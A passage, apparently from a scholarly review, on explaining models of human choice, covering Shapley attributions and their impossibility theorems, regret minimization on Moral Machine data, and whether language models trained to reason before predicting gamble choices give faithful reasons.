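S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are present. The formula gives the average rise in the prediction when i is added, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time. Adding fever first raises the prediction from 0.02 to 0.98, a gain of 0.96, while adding it second raises the prediction by only 0.01. The average is 0.485, and the white-cell count gets the same value. Ten inputs form 1,024 groups and thirty form more than a billion, so exact calculation becomes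 impractical as the number of inputs grows, and software estimates the values from a sample.

The two shares add up to 0.97, the whole gap between this patient and one with neither sign. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent input gets no credit and that an input's credit never falls when a change in the model increases its contribution. Only Shapley values satisfy all three conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out this result again in full.

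### What the numbers mean

Leave-one-out and Shapley attribution differ by a factor of almost fifty here because either sign alone is nearly enough to produce the prediction. Leave-one-out removes the fever only while the high white-cell count is still present, so the prediction barely changes. Shapley attribution also considers the order in which fever is added first and accounts for nearly all of the change in the prediction.

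Both numbers are correct. If this patient's fever went away and nothing else changed, the predicted probability would fall by 0.01, but this does not mean that fever has no effect on the network's predictions. The 0.485 is fever's share of the difference in predicted probability between this patient and a patient with neither sign, not the amount the probability would fall if the fever were cured.

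The gap between the two methods also depends on the scale. The 2026 audit *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, which examines models that make decisions rather than predict people's, computes Shapley values on log-odds because such models' probabilities can be very close to 0 or 1. On that scale, leave-one-out gives each sign 0.70 and Shapley attribution gives each 4.24, so the two differ by a factor of about six instead of almost fifty.

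Lundberg and Lee tested whether Shapley values match the way people assign credit. They described a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither, and asked 30 people to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. The first symptom adds 5 and the second takes away 3, so the Shapley value of each is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. People's answers agreed with the Shapley values much more than with LIME's. This shows that Shapley values are plausible, but it is not evidence that people will use them correctly. A credit of +1 suggests that losing the cough would lower the score, but the score would rise from 2 to 5.

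### The comparison population

In the two-sign example, removing a sign means that the patient does not have it. Most inputs have no value that means "absent", because every patient has some temperature and every gamble has some payoff. Attribution methods therefore replace the removed inputs with values from other cases, which somebody has to choose, and v(S) becomes the average prediction over those cases.

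*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that this decision can greatly change the answer. When the replacement values come from a fixed comparison group, the Shapley value is the average of the values obtained by comparing the case with each member of the group. Suppose the patient with both signs is compared with the other patients on her surgical ward, of whom 90% have a high white-cell count without fever and 10% have neither sign. Compared with someone who has only the high count, her prediction is 0.01 higher, and all of that goes to fever. Compared with someone who has neither sign, fever gets 0.485 as before. Fever's average credit is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.485 ≈ 0.058, down from 0.485 because the comparison group has changed.

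Merrick and Taly's own example is a model that advises a moving company and recommends every man and no women. Half the applicants are men who lift well, four in ten are men who do not, and one in ten is a woman who does not. For a man who lifts well, three ways of filling in missing inputs give three different results:

| How missing inputs are filled in | Credit to being male | Credit to lifting well |
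|---|---|---|
| From applicants who share the inputs that are present | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| From all applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| From all possible combinations, equally weighted | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The first row credits lifting although the model never uses it. All the good lifters in this population are men, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises his expected score from 0.9 to 1. Someone checking the model for discrimination would conclude that sex and lifting mattered equally. The second row avoids this error, but the credit for being male is small because most applicants are men.

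Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that no way of filling in the inputs is best in general, because each suits a different question. An analyst can vary the inputs independently to learn how the model responds when one changes, but must also allow for the effects of one input on another to learn what would happen to a real person. For example, a patient whose infection clears will probably lose both signs of it at once. Watson proposes that the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison. Someone with an average credit score might ask why it is not higher and compare herself only with people of her age and income. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also considers interpreting Shapley values as contrastive explanations, the kind people tend to give one another.

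Better computation does not settle how to define v(S). *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks, and it still treats this definition as a central question.

### The impossibility theorems

The sickness score could be a freak case in which a positive attribution happens to mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the comparison population:

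Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference case to the case being explained.

The theorem also depends on three conditions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. Some of the comparison population must lie outside the range of values the user asks about. The family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and attributions are reliable for them.

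Suppose a user wants to know whether the predicted probability of treatment rises or falls as a patient's temperature increases from its present value. She has a rule that turns the attribution into an answer. The rule's sensitivity is the share of falling models that it correctly calls falling, and its specificity is the share of rising models that it correctly calls rising, each taken for the worst model in the family. The theorem states that

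specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "falling" at random 90% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better.

An example with a single input shows why. Two networks predict treatment from temperature alone, and both give a probability of 0.60 at 38.5 °C. At 39 °C, the probability rises to 0.70 in one network and falls to 0.50 in the other. We can adjust both networks' predictions for patients with normal temperatures until each network averages 0.40 over the comparison population. Completeness then forces both to have the same attribution, 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, although they respond to a rising fever in opposite ways. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both.

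The theorem applies to Shapley values because they are complete, which is also what makes them attractive. Completeness requires the values to add up to the whole difference in prediction between the case and the comparison population. Each value therefore depends on what the model does far from the case, although the user is asking what it does nearby. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out, which is not complete. In the two-sign example, its attributions add up to 0.02, while the full difference is 0.97.

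The proof concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For twenty cases per network, they used attributions to judge whether the output would be higher if an input went up or down, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. Only one of the datasets, on credit approvals, resembles a record of human decisions, so it is uncertain how badly attributions would do on models of choice.

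### Asking the model directly

The theorems apply to conclusions drawn from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a user who can run the model does not have to rely on an attribution. She can decide exactly what she wants to know and evaluate the model on the inputs that would answer her question. To find out what the model would predict if the patient had no fever, she runs it on the same patient without the fever and gets 0.98.

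For a question about a range of values, she can try several at random. Suppose she wants to know whether the output moves by more than ε when one input changes by up to δ, and the output can never change by more than L per unit of input. With n random queries she will never raise a false alarm, and she will detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, which is practical for most networks. However, knowing L does not solve the problem for SHAP, because the impossibility result still holds for models with limited slopes.

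Direct queries keep the main advantage of explaining a model afterwards, which is that the model can take any form, but they do not provide a single all-purpose explanation. The user must know her question in advance, and that question could also be about a change of context. She also needs access to the model, so a patient who receives only a printed list of Shapley values cannot run the check.

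### From the model to the people

All of these methods explain the model, so a user who wants to know about people must take a further step. Reichman and colleagues noted in 2024 that LIME and SHAP had received little attention in research on human decisions.

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) comes close to such an application, although its data are ratings of risk rather than choices. The researchers fitted a neural network to the ratings, computed Shapley values for every tenth of a second of a driving event, and converted them into shares:

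pᵢ(t) = |φᵢ(t)| / Σⱼ |φⱼ(t)|

If the distance to another car had a value of 0.3 and its speed a value of −0.1, the shares would be 75% and 25%. The researchers interpret these as "cue utilisation", meaning how much people rely on each cue. They also compare the shares when risk is rising, steady or falling at the same overall level, to see whether the weighing depends on context. But the shares show how people use the cues only if the network weighs them as people do. The theorem also implies that a large Shapley value need not mean that the output is sensitive to the cue.

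### Using a black box to repair a theory

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, use an accurate network's predictions to find where a simple theory of human choice fails. A person then works out what the theory is missing and adds it. The final explanation is the amended theory, which people can read directly, so the method requires no attributions.

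The obvious way to find a theory's failures is to look for the largest differences between its predictions and the recorded choices. In a large dataset these are often flukes. Let f be the true share of people who choose an option, g the theory's prediction, and y the recorded share, which equals f plus random noise with variance σ². Then, on average over the problems,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

The gambling data has about sixteen people per problem, so if the true share is 50%, chance will typically move the recorded share by 12.5 percentage points. Among 13,000 problems, the largest discrepancies will mostly reflect chance.

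Agrawal and colleagues replace y with f̂, the prediction of a network trained on all the data. On average,

(f̂ − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

The last two terms come from the network's own errors. When their sum is smaller than σ², the gap between theory and network is a better guide to the theory's real mistakes than the gap between theory and data. Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted better than the theory. The method is named for regret over errors the theory could have avoided.

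They applied it to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. They used 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave each side a value:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side (girls, doctors, dogs and so on), and uᵢ is the value of one such character. Each λₘ is the strength of a moral rule, and fₘ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if not. At first there were two rules, one against swerving and one against saving people who cross illegally. The logistic function σ turned the difference between the two sides' values into a probability of saving the left side. This theory had 22 parameters, compared with over three thousand in the network.

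The largest gap between theory and data was in a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people made that choice, so the theory was probably right and the 99.4% figure unreliable. A researcher who trusted that figure would have tried to revise the theory unnecessarily.

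The largest gaps between theory and network were more informative. They occurred in dilemmas where the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one of these, the theory predicted that 69.9% of respondents would let the human die, the network predicted 27.2%, and the recorded share was 30.1%. In the theory, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the human's greater value. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people follow a separate rule of saving humans over animals.

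Another group of failures suggested a rule in favour of the young. Both contrasts were among six that the designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six as rules. They then repeated the process three more times:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting theory | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.823 |
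| With further contrasts, such as doctors against other humans | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final theory matched the network's accuracy, and readers can inspect every rule and weight in it. A search without the network would have been much harder, since even a simple description of the dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way combinations. But accuracy improved by only 1.2 percentage points, and equal accuracy does not establish that the theory and the network make the same predictions for the same reasons.

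The more valuable result was a set of hypotheses about people, which Agrawal and colleagues tested in three preregistered experiments with new participants. In the first, people chose whether to save a human or a dog. They saved criminals less often than other humans in all eighteen comparisons, by 11% to 28%. The second tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally but withdraw the excuse when an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. In the third, where there was no crossing signal, people treated pedestrians they valued less almost as if those pedestrians were crossing illegally, and all eight predictions held.

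These experiments tested people directly, so they guard against the possibility that the network had learned a quirk of the original data. They are weaker evidence about why people chose as they did. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the first result as dehumanisation, meaning that people do not apply to criminals the rule that humans come before animals. But if people placed a low value on criminals in general, they would also save them less often when the alternative is a dog, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The case for dehumanisation depends on the fitted theory, which already gave criminals their own value but still predicted these dilemmas badly until Agrawal and colleagues added a separate rule for choices between criminals and animals.

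## The view that a language model can state the reasons as it predicts

Scientific regret minimization leaves the hardest step, thinking of the missing rule, to a person. A language model might do that step, because it can write a possible reason in ordinary words and then predict the choice from that text. Words can also express context that a fixed list of inputs leaves out, such as the chooser's need for $26 to pay the fare home.

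Zhu and colleagues, whose study supplied the choice between a sure $27 and a gamble paying $25 or $92, trained a language model to write out its reasoning before predicting what people choose. They treat this chain of thought as a verbal theory of how people reach the decision. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The reasoning can therefore influence the prediction, whereas an attribution calculated afterwards cannot. But the prediction may not depend on the reasoning, so researchers have to test whether it does.

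### A reward for the prediction alone

Zhu and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion parameters. They added new parameters equal to about 1% of that number and trained only those, on 13,102 problems from choices13k. They kept another 1,462 problems for testing. In the prompt, they told the model that it is an insightful psychological theorist, asked it to explain its reasoning step by step, and then asked what percentage of people will choose each option.

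Nobody has a record of the true reasons behind these choices, so there is no correct reasoning for the model to copy. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only a score for each answer. For every gamble, the model writes twelve answers, each with its own reasoning and its own prediction. The main reward for an answer is

R = 1 − |o_B − p_B|

where o_B is the predicted share for option B and p_B is the share of people who chose it. An answer whose two shares do not add up to one gets nothing. A smaller format reward adds 0.25 if the answer contains exactly one prediction in the required format, and another 0.25 if the prediction comes after some reasoning.

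The algorithm then compares each answer with the other answers to the same gamble:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R₁₂)/12

Training makes every token in that answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the changes small, an update stops moving a token's probability further once it has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%, and a very light penalty applies to differences from the original Qwen.

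Suppose half of the people who faced the gamble in the running example chose B (an invented figure). In one answer, the model calculates that B is worth $31.70 on average, adds that many people will still want the sure $27, and predicts that 40% will choose B. The reward is 1 − |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.90. In another answer, it predicts 75% and gets 0.75. If the twelve rewards average 0.82, subtracting that average gives the two answers scores of +0.08 and −0.07. All twelve answers have the right format, so they get the same format reward, which doesn't affect these scores.

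The formula does not include the quality of the reasoning. If the answer with a reward of 0.90 had mistakenly given B's average as $37, its reward would still be 0.90, and training would make the mistake more likely along with the rest of the text. Training rewards good reasoning only to the extent that it leads to better numbers over many gambles.

The training was also fragile. The original form of the algorithm divides each Aᵢ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to gambles on which all twelve answers score about the same. With that step, the model came to write the same text for every problem, computing the two expected values and predicting 50% for each option, possibly because an even split is the most common result in choices13k. Rewards based on squared error, a different scoring rule, and bonuses for varied predictions all failed to prevent this,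 but removing the division worked.

### Equal accuracy without any reasons

Zhu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen on the same problems to give the percentages immediately, with no reasoning. One learned from the whole text of each problem and its answer. The other followed the method used for Centaur, in which only the human data count in the training. On the test problems, the reasoning model had a mean squared error of 0.0148, the copy trained on the whole text 0.0144 and the Centaur-style copy 0.0155. None of the differences is statistically significant, and all three models typically missed by about 12 percentage points. Peterson and colleagues' best conventional network had an error of 0.0113.

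The reasoning model's accuracy is therefore no evidence for the reasons it states. Two models that state no reasons predict equally well, and they took far less computation to train. Training with reasoning took 80 hours on four H100 processors, while each of the other copies took about five hours on a single, older A100.

Verbal reasoning might have more of an advantage when gambles are described in words, since there is no expected value to compute. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, collected predictions for 1,000 such choices. In one, an option that always pays 1 is described as one that "may seem appealing for its consistency", and the other option, which always pays at least 2, is described as one for people who want excitement. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reasons and had an error of 0.0121 on 100 held-out problems after training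 on the rest. Marantz and Plonsky also predicted choices from psychological features that a language model had extracted from the descriptions, such as which option had the better worst case. This method is closer to predicting from stated reasons, and its error was 0.0395. Nobody has yet reported how a model trained the way Zhu and colleagues trained theirs would do on these problems.

### Swapping the reasoning

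The reasoning model may use its reasoning even if it could predict as accurately without it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took the trained model's and the original Qwen's answers to the test problems, removed the final prediction from each, and asked the other model to complete the text. They also prompted the two copies that had learned to answer immediately to reason step by step, and did the same with their reasoning.

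| Model that makes the prediction | Source of the reasoning text | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | Itself | 0.0694 |
| Original Qwen | Model trained to reason | 0.0212 |
| Original Qwen | Ordinary copy | 0.0785 |
| Original Qwen | Centaur-style copy | 0.0728 |
| Model trained to reason | Itself | 0.0148 |
| Model trained to reason | Original Qwen | 0.0695 |

The original Qwen closed about 88% of the gap between the two models when it was given the trained model's texts. The trained model lost its whole advantage when it was given the original Qwen's texts, so it did not use anything it had learned about gamblers to correct a text that supported a different prediction. These results are good evidence that the text affects the prediction and that most of what the model gained in training reaches the prediction through the text.

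The texts from the other two copies did not help the original Qwen predict people's choices. Both copies predict those choices well when answering immediately, so a model can predict accurately and still write reasoning that conveys none of what it has learned. Training the text together with the prediction produces more useful reasoning than only asking an accurate predictor to explain itself.

But the swap does not show which part of the text has the effect. The researchers removed only the final prediction, in its required format, and the reasoning that remains often leads up to a number. For the running gamble, an invented example is "B is worth $4.70 more on average, but people like certainty, so a little over half will take A." A model that receives this text can convert "a little over half" into 55% and ignore the expected value and the remark about certainty. The error would fall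 as it did in the experiment, even though the reasons had contributed nothing.

A stricter test would remove every estimate from the text and keep the reasons. Another would keep the estimates and replace the reasons with false ones. If the prediction followed the reasons in both tests, we could attribute it to them. Zhu and colleagues report neither test.

A swap between two models also cannot show anything about people, because a text could completely control the prediction and still describe motives that nobody in the data had. Wang (2026) raises this objection to the study in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, but accepts that reasoning tied to predictions is stronger evidence than reasoning that merely sounds right.

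### A weaker model and a panel of readers

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a smaller model from Google. The copies that answered immediately did nearly as well as before, with errors of 0.0162 and 0.0163. The copy that reasoned first did much worse, with an error of 0.0526. It seldom calculated or compared expected values in its texts, which Zhu and colleagues think is a likely cause of its poor predictions.

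That fits with the result of the swap, since poor reasoning seems to have made the predictions less accurate. It also counts against treating the text as an account of what a good predictor must know. The Gemma copies that wrote nothing predicted people about as well as Qwen did, so a model can predict these choices accurately without writing down an expected value. The two versions of Gemma also differ in more than their reasoning, because reinforcement learning may work less well on a small model.

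The researchers also asked twenty volunteers, most of them graduate students or academics in psychology and computer science, to compare the original Qwen's reasoning with the trained model's on ten problems each. The volunteers did not know which model had produced which reasoning, and the researchers had removed the final predictions. The volunteers found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable in 61.5% of trials, significantly above chance but not by much (standard error 5.2 points). This measures how plausible the reasoning is, but the volunteers had no way of knowing whether it was faithful to the model or true of the gamblers.

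A larger exercise used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to score answers from different stages of training on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores rose slightly at first, levelled off after the first pass through the training data and then declined a little. The predictions kept improving after the scores had levelled off, and the error on the test problems reached its lowest point well into the third pass.

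### What the reasons say

Zhu and colleagues split the trained model's texts into separate thoughts and had GPT-4.1 label each one with standard psychological terms, to find out which theories the model relied on. The most frequent labels were expected value (6,495 mentions) and risk aversion (5,210). Loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains, had 1,676 mentions. The certainty effect, an extra preference for sure outcomes, had 1,453.

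Zhu and colleagues infer that researchers should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice, after decades of work on biases and shortcuts. This assumes that how often a reason appears in the texts reflects how much it matters to people, which may not be true. Qwen already calculated expected values and discussed attitudes to risk before training, so some of the mentions may carry over from the original model. The texts also rarely mention two of the tendencies built into BEAST, the hand-built model that predicted choices between gambles so well. Pessimism and regret aversion each came up in fewer than ten problems, so either BEAST predicts well using the wrong tendencies or the texts leave out something that matters.

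### Tests on artificial choices

Counting the reasons when the true rule is known settles such doubts. Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choice shares with artificial ones and trained Qwen again with the same rewards. They did this three times, with different artificial data each time.

In one version, everyone chooses the option with the higher expected value. The share for B is 1 if B is worth more on average, 0 if it is worth less, and 0.5 if the two are equal. In the running gamble, the planted share for B is therefore 1. The model's reasoning soon focused on computing and comparing expected values. References to rational choice theory and "all-or-nothing thinking" also began to appear, and both fit data where nearly every share is 0 or 1.

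Yet risk aversion still appeared in the texts, as the second most frequent reason after expected value, even though the planted rule maximizes expected value regardless of risk. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the prompt still asked the model to predict what people would choose. The reward did little to correct this, because it penalizes an unnecessary reason only if that reason makes the predicted share less accurate.

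The most revealing version planted a dislike of complexity. The only thing that mattered was how many possible outcomes each option had:

share choosing A = n_B / (n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of outcomes. In the running gamble A has one outcome and B has two, so two thirds of the artificial population take A. If B's top prize were $1,000 instead of $92, two thirds would still take A. This is the same tendency as in the imagined network that favoured options with fewer outcomes, for which "most people dislike risk" was a plausible but false explanation.

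The model learned the rule well. Its reward rose towards 0.97, so its predictions were off by about three percentage points on average. (Always predicting 50% would earn 0.83 on a gamble with one outcome against two.) Its texts changed in the right direction, with more remarks about simplicity and people avoiding options with too many possibilities. But complexity aversion rose only from about 16th place among the stated reasons to about 6th.

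So about five other reasons were more common than the only true one. Anyone who took the most frequent reasons in the texts as the explanation would have been wrong, and the high accuracy of the predictions would have made that explanation more convincing.

The result also bears on whether the texts are faithful to the model. If the model had based its predictions on payoffs and risks, it would have predicted different shares for gambles with the same numbers of outcomes but different prizes, and it could hardly have come within three points of a rule that ignores money. Most of the other reasons must therefore have had little effect on the predicted shares, even though they appeared immediately before the shares in the text.

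A reader might be better able to work out the planted rule from a single text than the ranking implies. The ranking counts mentions, and a text may mention expected value only to say that people will disregard it. GPT-4.1 may also have split one idea across several labels. In the experiment with human data, its labels included "complexity aversion", "simplicity preference", "simplicity bias" and "simplicity effect". If it did the same here, complexity would rank higher once the labels were combined. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether readers can do better, for example by asking people to identify the rule from the texts.

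The weakness also matters for the human data, where complexity aversion received just 11 mentions. The planted-rule test showed that a reason can determine every choice in the data and still be mentioned less often than other reasons in the texts, so the low count is poor evidence that people do not mind complexity. By comparison, the readable model that Cousins and colleagues fitted to simulated kidney decisions displayed both planted thresholds in its curves.

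In the last version, the researchers used no rule and drew each share at random between 0 and 1. The model collapsed to predicting 50% every time, which earns an average of 0.75 on random shares, and no reasoning can improve on that. The reasoning turned into gibberish in several languages. When reasoning could not improve the predictions, almost nothing in the training kept it intelligible besides the light penalty for drifting away from the original model.

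Zhu and colleagues conclude from these tests that the reasoning adapts to the structure of the data. They are right, because a model that only repeated textbook psychology would not have started writing about complexity. However, the tests also show that the model can keep giving old reasons after they have stopped being true. With real choices, an analyst cannot tell which reasons are left over in this way. A prompt that did not mention people or psychology might reduce the problem, but Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

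### What the model already knew

Zhu and colleagues accept that their method may not be able to produce a new theory. Many researchers suspect that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities a language model already has. If so, a model trained on texts from before 1979 would probably not have arrived at prospect theory, however many gambles it was then trained on. The experience with Gemma also suggests this, because the model was not calculating expected values before the training and did not start doing so afterwards. Zhu and colleagues think that a model might still apply an idea from physics or computer science to human behaviour, provided that the idea was already in the texts it was trained on.

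This limit affects the reasons as well as the discoveries. If people choose by a rule that has no name in the psychological literature, the model can learn to predict the rule's effects but will have to describe them in terms from existing theories. An analyst would then mistake the unknown rule for a familiar theory.

They also compare their approach with training an accurate model and explaining it afterwards. They claim that their approach avoids attribution methods, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed can be unreliable, and that a language model proposes its own hypotheses, whereas attributions are limited to features that researchers have chosen. They concede that people may sometimes come up with more creative ideas. Both claims are fair. Their claim that the method optimises predictions and explanations at the same time goes too far, because the reward depends only on the prediction,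 apart from the quarter point for putting some reasoning first.

Rewarding the explanations directly would require a judge. Zhu and colleagues considered asking experts on risky choice to compare explanations, but this would take far more expert time than is available. A stronger language model could replace the experts. Either judge could reward only what seems right to a well-informed reader, so the model being trained would learn to give plausible explanations.

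### Rewards for the reasoning itself

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) examines the same kind of training on 40 reasoning tasks, such as sorting words, transforming grids of numbers and solving small Sudokus. The models solve puzzles rather than predict human decisions, but most belong to the same Qwen family, and the reward also depends on the answer, not on the reasoning.

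They measured two properties. *Causal importance* is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the text off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared p_k, the probability of its original answer after k tokens, with p_T, the probability after the whole text of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model's answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, every p_k is close to p_T and the score is close to zero. *Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning is complete enough to follow. The researchers deleted every mention of the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if that model reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

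After training, a model with three billion parameters had lower causal importance in 19 of the 40 tasks and lower sufficiency in 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 in 18 tasks. After one Llama model was trained on a logic puzzle called futoshiki, its entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", the placeholder in its prompt. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen, the size that Zhu and colleagues used, did better on sufficiency, but its causal importance was still near zero in some tasks.

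Yu and colleagues suggest that models can solve many of these puzzles without reasoning. They trained more copies to answer immediately. These copies were about as accurate as the ones that reasoned where both scores had ended low, but less accurate by 0.18 on average where at least one score had ended high. On difficult mathematics problems, where the model seems to need the intermediate steps, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56 and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51.

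The swap indicates that the trained model's predictions about gambles depend on its written reasoning, because they became much worse when it received another model's text. The task itself does not seem to require reasoning, since the copies of Qwen that wrote none were just as accurate. The sufficiency test would also remove the answer from the text, which the swap does not do. It would need adapting, because deleting "55%" leaves "a little over half" in place.

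Two changes to training improved these scores on puzzles. Yu and colleagues added the sufficiency score to the ordinary reward in some runs and the causal-importance score in others. Raising one score generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. For eight tasks with very poor reasoning, they also first trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model. With 64 solutions per task, causal importance ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency ended at around 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and accuracy improved too.

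Only part of this carries over to human decisions. A bonus for causal importance could make a model rely more on the reasons it writes, which would help with faithfulness but would not make the reasons true of people. There are also no worked solutions to learn from, like those an expert can write for a puzzle, because nobody can demonstrate the correct account of why 60 people out of 100 took the $27.

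*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) uses training similar to that of Zhu and colleagues but changes the purpose of the reward. It describes a simulator, trained on about 21,000 human decisions, that predicts what a person will decide after reading a text and an explanation of it. A language model is then rewarded for explanations that should lead readers to good decisions. An explanation could do this without being faithful to any model or describing anyone's motives, so the method addresses a different question from that of Zhu and colleagues.

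### Making the stated reason do the predicting

Other systems from 2026 deal with the unused reasons more directly by turning the stated reason into a program that makes the predictions. In *auto-psych* (2026), a language model must first name, in one to three sentences, a single mental process that people might use, then write it as a statistical model that a computer can fit to choices. The instructions forbid averaging several shortcuts to improve the fit, and the system rejects models that do. These rules would exclude a text like those in the complexity test, with one true reason among many unused ones.

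*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) also pairs each verbal theory with a program. In one of its studies, people chose between options described by cues, each with a stated validity (how reliably it points to the better option). According to the winning theory, people add up the cues, weighting each by its validity raised to an exponent that varies from person to person. For someone with an exponent of 2, cues with validities of 0.9 and 0.6 would get weights of 0.81 and 0.36, so the better cue would count 2.25 times as much as the other instead of 1.5 times.

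Here a reader can check the description against the program line by line, and can change the exponent to see what the theory predicts for a different person. This connects the reason to the prediction much more closely than a chain of thought does. However, the theory has to be simple enough to write as a short program, and several theories may still fit. In the other theory that survived the same study, people switch between relying on the single best cue and adding up all the cues. *auto-psych* would reject this theory as a blend, though some people may well decide that way.

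## The view that predicting a choice and giving reasons do not yet explain it

A program can describe a mental process and predict choices well even if nobody uses that process. In the position paper that criticised Zhu and colleagues' study, Wang uses this possibility to argue more generally that language models should not yet get credit for explaining human decisions, even when they predict those decisions accurately and give sensible reasons for them.

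Wang separates three claims that researchers might make about a model. The first is that it predicts decisions, which accuracy on held-out choices supports directly. The second is that it writes coherent and psychologically informed reasons, which readers can judge. The third and strongest is that its account matches whatever generated, constrained or caused the decision. In the running example, a prediction of 60% for the sure $27 could be accurate, and "most people dislike risk" could be a plausible reason, even if people chose it because it was simpler to think about.

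Wang accepts that language models can predict choices, give possible reasons for them and suggest mechanisms worth testing, and does not rule out that they might one day explain some decisions. But the paper cites research suggesting that they model people as more rational than people are. If so, researchers should be cautious about Zhu and colleagues' finding that expected value was the most common reason in their model's texts.

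### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the woman who needs $26 for her fare home takes the sure $27, but only because she always picks the first option on the page. She knows she needs the fare, and that need would justify her choice, but it is not why she chose. Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. To explain a decision, we therefore have to say what caused it as well as show that it was sensible.

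James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to test such claims. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. An experimenter could give the woman a ticket home before she chooses. If she then takes the gamble, the fare was a cause of her earlier choice. If she still takes the $27, the fare probably did not matter, although she might have had another reason that was enough by itself. The experimenter could also print the options in the opposite order and see whether she takes the gamble when it comes first.

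Asking her would be easier, but her answer could be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence in 1977 that people often misreport what influenced them. In one of their studies, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. Wang also cites a 2005 study in which experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

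Self-reports can still be useful evidence, but they cannot be the standard for judging whether a model's explanation is true. A model could match a person's description of their own rules perfectly and be wrong about how that person decides. This matters for the kidney-allocation models of Cousins and colleagues, who based the form of the models on interviews.

### The evidence Wang asks for

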